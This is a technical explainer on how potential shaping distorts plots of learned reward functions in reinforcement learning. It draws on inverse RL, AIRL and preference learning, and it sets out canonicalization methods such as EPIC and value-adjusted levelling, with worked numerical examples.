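# Removing potential shaping from learned reward functions before people inspect them

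## Potential shaping and why raw reward plots mislead

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. A reward function sets how much each step earns. For most real tasks, nobody can write this function by hand, so engineers train a model, usually a neural network, to estimate it from human demonstrations or preferences. The estimate is called a learned reward. It makes sense to inspect its values before training an agent on it, to check that they match what people wanted.

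Potential shaping makes that check harder. It adds a term to the reward that can change the score of almost every step without changing the best behavior, so two rewards with the same best behavior can look nothing alike on a plot. Many researchers therefore want to simplify a learned reward before plotting it, a step they call preprocessing.

### States, actions and returns

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process. The agent takes an action a in state s, and the world moves to a next state s′, often with some randomness. The probabilities of these moves are called the transition dynamics. Each step (s, a, s′) is a transition, and the reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns it a number. A trajectory is a sequence of transitions, each starting in the state where the previous one ended.

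The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value function gives the expected return from each state when the agent follows that policy. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) ranks policies by their expected return over the possible starting states, and a policy at the top of that ranking is optimal.

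### Why anyone looks at the reward itself

The obvious way to test a learned reward is to train a policy on it and observe the policy's behavior. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They point out that a good reward can fail the test because the training algorithm did not manage to optimize it, and that a bad reward can pass. Suppose the user prefers outcome X to Y and Y to Z, but the learned reward ranks them X, Z, Y. The reward passes the test if X is available, because the agent correctly goes to X. If X later becomes unavailable, the agent goes to Z, the outcome the user likes least.

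Jenner and Gleave (2022) note in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that training a policy can take a great deal of compute in complex environments, and that training one for every environment where the reward might have to work is typically infeasible.

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found a flaw in a learned reward that rollouts would have missed. Their agent moved around a small grid with a goal block in one of two corners, and the true reward was 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. They trained a network to predict that reward directly from examples, which ought to be easier than learning from noisy human data. When they erased the goal block from the picture, the network's output was close to 1, as if the agent had just covered the block. The network had learned to detect whether a goal block was still visible.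 Yet policies trained on this reward earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward, even in a version of the grid with two goals. Michaud and colleagues remark that the flaw would cause trouble in a world with an object that removes all the goal blocks, because the agent would head directly to that object.

So there is a good case for reading the reward directly. The difficulty is knowing which features of its values matter.

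### Adding a potential

Designers have long added extra reward to guide an agent that would otherwise wander for a long time before it earned any. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on a 1999 paper of the same name, describes how this can fail. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for riding toward a goal but did not penalize riding away, and the rider circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters. In Klassen's simplified version, every step gives a reward of −1 and each step toward the goal adds 3. A step forward and a step back then total +1, and without discounting the agent can repeat that forever.

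The cure is to take the bonus back whenever the agent retreats. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to each transition:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. Its effect on the return of a trajectory with T steps follows from writing out the added terms with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1))]

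Each potential between the two ends appears once with a plus and once with a minus, at the same discount. The sum telescopes, and what is left is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies is unchanged. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the route.

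The argument covers bad policies as well as optimal ones. As Klassen notes, shaping lowers the value of every policy in state s by exactly Φ(s), and it lowers the expected return after any first action by the same amount. The advantage is the difference between these two quantities, so Φ(s) cancels and advantages do not change.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition dynamics. They also proved the converse, that any other added term can lead to suboptimal policies without further assumptions about the environment. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number also preserves the optimal policies, but it only changes the reward's scale.) Gleave and colleagues state the converse more sharply, saying that for any added term that is not potential shaping, there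 is some combination of reward and dynamics in which no policy that was optimal under the original reward remains optimal.

"Whatever the dynamics" includes absurd worlds, such as a grid in which the agent can teleport, and the 1999 proof relies on them because it allows every state to lead to every other. Jenner and colleagues showed that the converse holds without teleportation, provided that whenever a state has two possible successors, the rules allow different actions to lead to them. This sets a fairly firm boundary for cleaning up a reward plot. Removing shaping is safe even if the environment later changes, but removing anything beyond shaping and scale requires knowledge of the environment.

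### Episodes that end

Many tasks end at a goal or after a fixed number of steps. The leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) then does not vanish, and because the agent's actions affect which state the episode ends in, the term can change which policy is best.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. Entering g₁ earns 0 and entering g₂ earns 100, so the agent should choose g₂. If Φ(g₁) = 1000, Φ(g₂) = 10 and the state before them has potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ for g₁ and 100 + 10γ for g₂, and the agent wrongly prefers g₁ for any γ above 10/99 (roughly 0.1). Setting the shaping reward of the last step to zero does not help, because the same imbalance can arise one step earlier.

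Requiring Φ(s_T) = 0 wherever an episode stops does work. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains intuitively that each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts, but no step follows the last one, so its potential is never subtracted. According to Grześ, the 1999 paper restricted the shaping rewards in goal states but did not consider the potentials of those states. His condition also applies to runs that a time limit cuts short. The state where such a run stops needs potential zero in that run but can keep its ordinary potential in others. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) warns that if a program learns the potential, its designers must impose the condition themselves, because learning does not guarantee it.

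### An example with three states

An example environment has three states, A, B and G. The agent can move from any state to any other or stay put, and the task never ends. The reward is 1 for moving to G or staying there and 0 otherwise, and γ = 0.9. Shaping with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 5 and Φ(G) = 10 changes the reward for moving from B to G, for instance, from 1 to 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 5.

| From | Original, to A | Original, to B | Original, to G | Shaped, to A | Shaped, to B | Shaped, to G |
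|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | −5 | −0.5 | 5 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 1 | −10 | −5.5 | 0 |

The original half clearly shows that only G matters. In the shaped half, resting in G scores 0, the same as resting in A. Moving from A to B looks valuable at 4.5, and leaving G looks very bad. A reader could reasonably conclude that this reward is for making progress and that the goal is worthless once reached.

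But shaping does not change the returns from A, because Φ(A) is 0. Going straight to G and staying there returns 10 under both rewards. The original reward gives the endless stream of 1s, which returned 10 above, and the shaped reward gives 10 on the first step and nothing afterward. Under both rewards, going by way of B returns 9 and staying in A returns 0. From B, going straight to G returns 10 originally and 5 after shaping, while staying in B returns 0 originally and −5 after shaping. Shaping lowers both returns by Φ(B) = 5, so the gap between them is still 10.

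Resting at the goal G scores zero because the shaping term happens to cancel the true reward exactly. Whenever a state leads back to itself, shaping adds γΦ(s) − Φ(s), or −(1 − γ)Φ(s), which for G is −0.1 × 10 = −1. A different value of Φ(G) would have given a different score. Canonicalization, which preprocesses a reward by a fixed rule, turns both halves of the table into the same table and does not require knowing Φ.

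If the episode ends on arrival in G, the potential of G must be 0. If B keeps its potential of 5, reaching the goal from B gives a reward of 1 − 5 = −4, while staying in B gives only −0.5 per step, so the individual rewards seem to punish success. But staying in B forever gives a discounted total of −5, so finishing is still better by 1, the same margin as in the unshaped task.

*Reward Machines* (2020) gives an example of this with γ = 0.9, in which an agent has to get coffee in an office. After potential shaping, each step without progress earns the agent 0.09 before it has the coffee and 0.1 afterward. Breaking a decoration, which ends the episode in failure, earns it 0.9 or 1.0. An auditor who saw only those numbers would probably reject the reward, even though the optimal policy is still the intended one.

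### What shaping does to the two usual plots

When the states form a small grid, a single heatmap can show the reward for every transition. Jenner and Gleave divide each square of a 10 × 10 grid into a central circle, whose color gives the reward for staying, and four triangles, whose colors give the reward for leaving in each direction. Their simplest reward is 1 on a goal square in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. Without shaping, its heatmap is blank except for one bright square.

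Shaping adds −(1 − γ)Φ(s) to every circle and γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every triangle. Suppose γ is 0.99 and Φ is minus the number of steps to the goal. Staying on the goal square still scores 1, but a step toward the goal now scores 18 − 0.99 × 17 = 1.17 from 18 squares away and 1.01 from two squares away. Half the triangles on the map are at least as bright as the goal, so the only feature that mattered no longer stands out. The two sides of a border also take on nearly opposite colors, because the agent loses by crossing back what it gained by crossing, apart from the discount. The three-state table has the same pattern, with 4.5 from A to B and −5 from B to A.

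Gleave and colleagues printed heatmaps of two reward functions on a 3 × 3 grid, one of which is a shaped and rescaled copy of the other. The heatmaps look dissimilar at first glance because the original is mostly empty and the copy is full of values.

Shaping can change even the overall brightness of a heatmap. In a task that never ends, a potential equal to c/(γ − 1) in every state adds exactly c to every reward, so neither zero nor the sign of a reward has any special meaning. In tasks with terminal states, the potential has to be zero at the end, so a uniform shift is no longer a form of shaping.

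Most environments have too many transitions to show in a heatmap, so people usually run a policy and plot the reward at each step instead. Jenner and Gleave use such plots for mountain car, a standard task where an underpowered car has to get up a hill. Michaud and colleagues use them for Atari games, where a sound reward curve stays at 0 and jumps to 1 whenever the player scores.

With γ close to 1, shaping adds roughly the change in potential from one step to the next. The shaped curve rises while the agent moves to states of higher potential and dips when it turns back, whether or not the task rewards either move. In the three-state example, if the agent goes from A to B to G and stays there, the original curve is 0, 1, 1, 1 and the shaped curve is 4.5, 5, 0, 0. If the agent shuttles between A and G, the original curve is 1, 0, 1, 0 and the shaped curve swings between 10 and −10. The shaped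 curve can also jump suddenly at the end of an episode, because the last step has to subtract all the potential the agent has built up.

When potentials are negative, shaping can give every step of a loop a positive reward, so positive rewards all the way round a loop are not by themselves evidence of a real flaw. This is how the idle agent in the coffee example earns 0.1 per step. Bahrpeyma explains that shaping can be positive on single steps in a loop, and that the theorem only rules out an agent gaining by looping relative to the original objective.

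The area under a reward curve is also misleading. The cancellation works only when each reward is properly discounted, and the area is an undiscounted sum. Over a hundred steps of resting in G, the original rewards add up to 100 and the shaped ones to 0, although both functions rank the agent's possible choices the same way. Comparing properly discounted totals of whole runs is safer, but only if the runs begin in the same state. Gleave and colleagues showed that when starting states vary, a large enough potential on those states can push the correlation between the returns of two arbitrary reward functions toward 1 or −1.

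## Why learned rewards contain shaping

Potential shaping usually enters a learned reward through the training data, rather than because engineers add it on purpose. Demonstrations don't determine the potential, so the learned reward can contain an arbitrary one. Preference comparisons can in principle determine it, but the people making them often judge in a way that adds shaping to the learned reward.

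### What demonstrations reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward to recordings of an expert at work. This requires a model of how the expert's choices depend on the reward, usually the maximum-entropy model. In this model, the expert maximizes expected return plus a bonus for randomness, so better actions are more likely but every action has some chance. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model is equivalent to the dynamic discrete choice model used in economics. In the economic version, the agent always picks the best action, but random shocks that the observer cannot see change how attractive each action is.

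For a reward r(s, a) that depends only on the state and the action, three equations define the model:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(S′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here S′ is the random next state and E averages over it. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the model's policy. V(s) is a smoothed maximum of the Q-values in state s, and π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s.

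Adding c(s) − γE[c(S′)] to the reward, where c is any function of the state, does not change the expert's behavior. Suppose this addition raises every Q(s, a) by c(s). Then V(s) also rises by c(s), because adding the same amount to every exponent raises the logarithm of the sum of exponentials by that amount. In the first equation, the discounted future value rises by γE[c(S′)] and the new reward term subtracts that amount, so Q(s, a) rises by c(s), as supposed. The equations have only one bounded solution, so this must be it. The policy depends on Q − V, where c(s) cancels, so it stays the same.

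The converse takes even less work. If two rewards r₁ and r₂ lead to the same policy, then Q₁ − V₁ = Q₂ − V₂ for every action. Hence Q₁ − Q₂ equals V₁ − V₂, which depends on the state alone. Call it c(s), and the first equation gives

r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) = c(s) − γE[c(S′)].

This is potential shaping with Φ = −c, averaged over the next state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) states the result in both directions, and Kang traces it to a 2002 paper by the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar. More demonstrations in the same environment do not help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows the expert's policy perfectly.

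The reward is easier to infer from the maximum-entropy expert, because the frequency of each mistake indicates how bad that mistake is. Skalse and colleagues show that an expert who never makes mistakes leaves more than shaping undetermined, because the penalty for each wrong action can be any positive amount as long as the same actions stay optimal. They also warn that real human demonstrations rarely fit either model exactly.

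### The log-policy solution

One reward in the equivalent family can be written down without inverse reinforcement learning. It is r(s, a) = log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. The exponentials of these rewards sum to 1 over the actions in every state, so V = log 1 = 0 everywhere solves the second equation. With V = 0, the first equation gives Q = log π, and the third gives exactly the expert's policy.

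*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this the trivial solution. Anyone can compute it by training a classifier to predict the expert's next action, and the log-probabilities that a language model assigns to tokens are rewards of the same kind. The third equation also shows how it relates to the true reward:

log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(S′)] − V(s)

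The log-policy is the true reward shaped with the expert's value function as the potential. It is also the maximum-entropy version of the advantage.

A perfect fit to the demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward describes the task. Any policy that gives every action some chance has a log-policy reward that fits it perfectly, even if the person following it had no coherent goal. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, for tasks of fixed length, ordinary imitation by maximum likelihood is equivalent to a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. The candidate rewards in that form are the log-policies multiplied by the weight of the randomness bonus. The equivalence holds for finite data as well as in the limit of infinite data.

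An example shows how different the two rewards can look. It uses the states A, B and G again, with γ = 0.9, but the reward now depends only on the current state. A step earns 1 if it begins in G and 0 otherwise. The agent has three buttons, a, b and g, which take it to A, B and G from any state. Solving the equations gives V(G) = 15.95 and V(A) = V(B) = 14.95, and the expert presses g about 55% of the time.

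| Button | True reward in A or B | True reward in G | Log-policy in A or B | Log-policy in G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| b | 0 | 1 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| g | 0 | 1 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

The true reward depends only on the state, while the log-policy depends only on the button. A reader of the log-policy columns would conclude that being in G has no value and that someone likes pressing g. Since the two rewards differ only by shaping, they still lead to the same behavior and give the same difference in value between one policy and another.

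### When the dynamics change

That agreement depends on how the buttons are wired. If an engineer swaps two wires so that a leads to G and g leads to A, the best plan from A under the true reward is to press a at every step, which returns 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Under the log-policy reward, the best plan is still to press g at every step, which keeps the agent in A forever and earns a true return of 0.

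The averaging in the free term causes the problem. When a reward has the form R(s, a, s′), potential shaping contains Φ(s′), where s′ is the state the agent actually reaches, so the term adjusts to new dynamics. A reward of the form r(s, a) does not depend on s′. Its free term c(s) − γE[c(S′)] contains an average over the training dynamics, and this average stays the same when the dynamics change. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) gave this argument for deterministic environments in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and van der Laan and colleagues extend the warning to the discount factor. The log-policy compares policies correctly only under the transition probabilities and the γ that governed the expert's choices.

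Letting the learned reward depend on the next state does not solve the problem by itself. In the example, button g and state G always occurred together during training, so the demonstrations do not determine whether the score of −0.60 belongs to the button or to the state. Skalse and colleagues prove that maximum-entropy behavior determines a reward R(s, a, s′) only up to shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible next states while keeping its expected value for each state and action, and can freely change the reward of impossible transitions. They also show that a reward can fit the training behavior perfectly and still have any expected value in deployment for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ between training and deployment.

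Demonstrations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. If an expert switched to button a after the rewiring, that would show that the reward depends on the state rather than the button.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* lists three purposes for which the log-policy is not enough: predicting behavior under new dynamics, predicting behavior under a new discount factor, and interpreting the structure of the reward, which is what someone does with a reward plot. For these purposes, the paper adds a normalization that selects one solution, as many economists do, for instance by fixing the reward of one action in every state.

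### A separate network for the shaping

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, tries to learn the potential separately so that it can be thrown away. It trains a policy together with a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a transition came from the expert or from the policy. The discriminator has the form

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s)),

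where f is a learned score and π is the policy in training. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which works out to f − log π. This pushes the policy toward transitions with a high score and, through the second term, toward randomness.

If training succeeds completely, the policy matches the expert and no classifier can do better than D = 1/2. Then exp f must equal π(a|s), so f = log π(a|s). An unrestricted network thus converges to the log-policy. To avoid this, Fu and colleagues split the score into two networks:

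f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The network h can absorb the potential, and g is meant to keep the reward. If the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, the score at the end of training is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), and the obvious way to split it is g = r and h = V.

To see whether other splits are possible, let Δ = h − V be the error in h and δ = g − r the error in g. Subtracting the two expressions for f gives

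δ(s) = Δ(s) − γΔ(s′)

for every transition. The left side does not depend on s′, so Δ must be the same for all states that the agent can reach from s in one step. If such links connect all the states, Δ is one constant k everywhere and δ = (1 − γ)k. The network g then equals the true reward plus a constant. In the button example, g comes out exactly 1 higher in G than in A and B. Its plot would show what the task rewards, although f has the same misleading values as the log-policy.

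The split depends on several conditions, which Kang examines one at a time:

- The reward network must not see the action. If g may depend on a, then any h at all can be completed to a perfect fit by setting g(s, a) = log π(a|s) − γh(s′) + h(s), where s′ is the state that a leads to. The separate shaping network then separates nothing.
- With random transitions, log π(a|s) does not depend on where the agent happens to land, but h(s′) does, so f may be unable to match it. Even a score that matches on average leaves some potential free if different actions lead to the same average Δ. Recovery is still possible when the transition probabilities are varied enough to rule this out.
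- One-step links must connect the states. On a checkerboard where the agent has to move to a neighboring square at every step, black squares lead only to white ones and white only to black. The error in h can take one value on white squares and another on black, and a heatmap of g would then show a checkerboard that has nothing to do with the task. Allowing the agent to stay where it is would fix this.
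- Training must reach the exact equilibrium. Before that, f partly describes the current policy instead of the expert.

Fu and colleagues tested the first condition on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where only actions taken in one state earned a reward. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant. The state-action version learned a shaped advantage instead. After the transition probabilities changed, a policy trained on that advantage did only marginally better than random.

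The same difference appeared in larger tasks. In one, the agent had to go around a wall on the left during training and on the right during the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led it to the goal, while rewards that used the action sent it along the old path, now blocked. In another, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run, then had two of its legs disabled and shrunk. A policy trained on the state-only reward crawled forward and scored 130 on average over five runs, while policies trained on the alternatives did not move forward. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, so the recovered reward was useful but did not match the true reward in practice.

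Restricting the reward to the state can also worsen imitation when the environment stays the same. On half-cheetah, a standard running task, AIRL scored 1,839 with an unrestricted reward, close to the expert's 1,811, but only 892 with a state-only reward. People who want a readable reward may therefore have to accept one that fits the expert's behavior less well. Many tasks, such as those that penalize effort, also have true rewards that can't be written as a function of the state alone.

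### What preference comparisons can settle

Preference data are different in principle. A person watches two trajectory fragments and says which is better, and the training program fits a reward that predicts the answers. The standard model assumes that the person chooses fragment 1 with probability

exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the discounted sums of reward within the fragments. For a fragment that runs from s₀ to s_n in n steps, shaping changes this sum by γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀). If both fragments have the same length and the same first and last states, the changes are equal and cancel. If the endpoints differ, the changes usually differ too, and the shaped reward predicts different answers.

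In the first three-state example, only moving to G or staying there earned 1. The original rewards for a step from A to B and a step of staying in G are therefore 0 and 1, and the model predicts that people comparing the two choose staying in G about 73% of the time. The shaped rewards are 4.5 and 0, which lowers the prediction to 1%, so a few dozen answers would be enough to reject the shaped reward. But people could also compare two paths from A to G, one that goes through B and one that waits a step in A first. Both paths total 0.9 under the original reward and 9 under the shaped reward, so no number of comparisons between them could tell the rewards apart.

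Skalse and colleagues work out what comparisons determine about the reward in the limit of infinite data. Comparisons of all possible fragments, of any length, determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. They leave no shaping undetermined because they include comparisons of single transitions with empty fragments, which reveal each reward directly. Comparisons of whole, endless trajectories from the task's starting states determine less. Shaping changes the return of such a trajectory by −Φ(s₀), so it doesn't affect these comparisons if the potential has the same value in all starting states, whatever its values elsewhere.

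Actual data sets lie somewhere between these cases. For example, if all fragments have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both sums by the same amount, so people's answers cannot determine that constant. If people compare few fragments, their answers may leave the potential undetermined even though enough data would determine it.

The strong result also depends on the exact form of human error. Under the standard model, people disagree more often when two fragments are close in value, so the frequency of each answer reveals the size of the difference. If people made no errors, their answers would reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons of fragments can fail to rule out distortions that preserve the order of all the rewards and the position of zero but change the distances between them. Such distortions are generally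 not shaping, and in some environments they change the optimal policy.

### Why people teach shaped rewards anyway

If fragment comparisons can rule out shaping, the most likely reason that rewards learned from them still contain it is that people do not judge fragments by the reward inside them.

For example, a robot might earn a reward only when it reaches a door. In one clip it walks toward the door, in another it walks away, and neither clip shows it arriving. Both clips have a total reward of 0, so the standard model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. But most people would prefer the first clip, because they can see the progress. The training program can fit that preference only by giving steps toward the door higher rewards than steps away from it, which amounts to adding a potential that rises toward the door.

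*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox et al., 2023) analyzes the case in which people judge a fragment by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. The sum of the optimal advantages of those actions then predicts people's answers. A program that takes the answers for judgments of reward therefore learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which Knox and colleagues describe as a highly shaped reward. With deterministic dynamics, the optimal advantage equals r(s, a) + γV*(s′) − V*(s), where V* is the value function of the optimal policy.

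Shaping with V* as the potential can hide the goal on a heatmap. Suppose reaching the door earns 1 and ends the episode, and γ = 0.9. V* is then 1 at one step from the door, 0.9 at two steps, and 0.81 at three. Moving from two steps away to one scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. Entering the door scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so it looks no better than any other correct step. Only mistakes score differently. For example, moving back from one step away to two scores 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19.

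More data would not remove this kind of shaping. Demonstrations don't determine the potential in a learned reward, so it depends on the network's design and training. If the reward is learned from people who judge by regret, their answers do determine a particular potential, and more data brings the network closer to it.

### The same unknown in diffusion policies

Recent robots often use diffusion policies, which start from a random action and remove noise step by step until a plausible expert action remains. The network that removes the noise learns the direction in which to change an action so that the expert would be more likely to take it. This direction is the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the action.

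*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this to recover a reward from such a policy. Under the maximum-entropy model, log π(a|s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), up to the scale set by the randomness bonus. Since V(s) does not depend on the action, log π and Q have the same gradient with respect to the action, up to that scale. The paper's system, EnergyFlow, trains a network to output a single number, the energy, for each state and action, and uses the energy's gradient to remove the noise. Integrating this gradient recovers Q only up to an unknown constant c(s), which is separate for each state. The energies therefore rank actions within a state correctly but cannot reliably show which of two states is better.

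This offset resembles the free term from the demonstrations, but it needs different treatment when the energies are plotted as rewards. An unknown c(s) in Q is harmless if one then computes the reward from the first equation of the maximum-entropy model, because the reward changes only by c(s) − γE[c(S′)], which is shaping. Ji and colleagues instead use the negative energy itself as the reward, so the offset adds c(s) without the matching next-state term. They acknowledge that this is generally not potential shaping and can change the optimal policy. In the first three-state example, adding 2 to the reward of every action in B would make an agent stay in B forever rather than go to G.

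A reward network can learn a different constant offset for each state. The offset cancels when the reward is used to guide a robot's choice between actions in the same state, and subtracting a baseline for each state removes it. It does not cancel in a heatmap that compares states. Removing only potential shaping would leave part of the offset in place, so a bright region might reflect only the constants the network happened to learn there.

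## Formulas that pick one reward from each equivalent family

Training data often don't determine the potential in a learned reward, so anyone who plots the reward has to choose one. A canonicalization makes that choice with a fixed formula. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires that the formula change a reward only by potential shaping and give the same output for all rewards that differ only by shaping. Two canonical plots therefore differ only if the rewards differ by more than shaping.

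A potential has one number per state, so a formula needs one condition per state to determine it. In the three-state example, the reward has nine entries and the potential has three, which leaves six numbers that shaping cannot change. Existing formulas impose different conditions, so they put the zero of the plot in different places. This can greatly change what a reader concludes, even though the ranking of policies stays the same.

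### EPIC: an average of zero in every state

Gleave and colleagues introduced a canonicalization as the first step of EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), their measure of the distance between two reward functions. The user chooses a distribution over states and a distribution over actions. S and S′ are independent random draws from the state distribution, A is a random draw from the action distribution, and the canonical reward is

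C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

A shorthand makes this easier to follow. Let m(s) = E[R(s, A, S′)] be the average reward for a random jump out of s, and let m̄ be the average of m over the state distribution. Then

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄.

Now shape R with a potential Φ whose average is Φ̄. This adds γΦ̄ − Φ(s) to m(s) and (γ − 1)Φ̄ to m̄, so the last three terms together change by

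γ[γΦ̄ − Φ(s′)] − [γΦ̄ − Φ(s)] − γ(γ − 1)Φ̄ = Φ(s) − γΦ(s′).

The reward itself changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the two changes cancel. The proof works for any choice of the two distributions.

With uniform distributions, the original reward of the three-state example has m = 1/3 in every state. The correction is 0.9/3 − 1/3 − 0.9/3 = −1/3 everywhere, so entering or staying in G gets a reward of 2/3 and every other move gets −1/3. The shaped reward has very different averages, with m(A) = 4.83, m(B) = −0.17, m(G) = −5.17 and m̄ = −0.17. The reward for going from A to G changes from 10 to 10 − 4.65 − 4.83 + 0.15 = 0.67. The reward for staying in G changes from 0 to 0 − 4.65 + 5.17 + 0.15 = 0.67, and the reward for going from A to B changes from 4.5 to −0.33. After canonicalization, all nine entries of the shaped reward match those of the original.

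For any reward, the canonical values of random jumps out of a state average to zero, because m(s) + γm̄ − m(s) − γm̄ = 0. A positive value therefore means that a transition is better than the average random jump from the same state, assuming the agent keeps jumping at random afterward. The −1/3 in the example reflects this comparison rather than a penalty that someone designed.

EPIC's formula needs the reward, the discount factor and the two distributions, but not the transition dynamics. It therefore evaluates the reward on transitions that may be impossible in the environment. Gleave and colleagues consider this an advantage, since such transitions may become possible in deployment, but a reward network that was not trained on them can return arbitrary values for them.

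The averages also spread errors. Adding 1 to the reward for moving from A to B raises that entry of the canonical table by only 0.57. It also lowers the entry for A to G by 0.43, raises the entries for moving into A from B or G by 0.2, and shifts the other five by 0.13 or less. The spread is entirely shaping, so it does not harm behavior, but it makes the error harder to locate on a plot. Gleave and colleagues prove that an error spreads more when the transition it affects has a high probability under the chosen distributions, which is one reason they recommend broad distributions.

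Because the formula ignores the dynamics, it preserves differences that matter only in some environments. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a 3 × 3 grid, Path and Cliff, that lead to the same optimal policy if every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff is to walk along the top row and accept a penalty of 1 rather than risk falling off a cliff, which carries a penalty of 4. The canonical versions of Path and Cliff have a correlation of about 0.85. Two equivalent rewards have a correlation of 1, even if one is a rescaled copy of the other, because correlation ignores scale. The canonical rewards keep their scale, so anyone viewing two side by side has to match the scales first.

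### Value-adjusted levelling: zero for a chosen policy

EPIC's correction is itself potential shaping. Its potential is the value function of an agent that chooses actions at random in a world where every action leads to a random state drawn from the state distribution. This value function is V(s) = m(s) + γm̄/(1 − γ). Shaping R with V as the potential adds γV(s′) − V(s) = γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄, which is EPIC's correction.

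Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use a value function from the real environment instead. Their value-adjusted levelling (VAL) takes any fixed policy, computes its value function V under R, and returns

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is now the random next state after action a in state s. This is the policy's advantage. The terms R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) average to the expected return of taking action a once and then following the policy, and subtracting V(s) leaves the amount by which a beats the policy's average action. Since shaping does not change advantages, all rewards that differ only by shaping give the same result.

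Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour similarly prove that, for fixed-length tasks with rewards of the form r(s, a), the advantage is zero under every policy exactly when the reward consists of shaping alone. They also show that if the advantage is zero on every step one policy takes, the reward can still have any value on the steps that policy never takes.

The zero point of VAL's output depends on the policy. In the three-state example, a policy that picks its next state uniformly has V = 10/3 everywhere, and VAL gives 2/3 for entering or staying in G and −1/3 for all other transitions, as EPIC does. A policy that always goes to G has V = 10 everywhere, and the values become 0 and −1, so only mistakes have nonzero values. A policy that always goes to A has V = 0 everywhere, so VAL returns the original rewards of 1 and 0.

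A reference policy that always stays in place gives a much worse plot. Its value is 10 in G and 0 elsewhere, so entering G scores 10, leaving G scores −10, and every other move scores 0, including staying in G. For moves between A and G, these scores match the misleading shaped table. The plot is still canonical, because any equivalent reward would produce the same one, but it would mislead a reader who does not know the reference policy.

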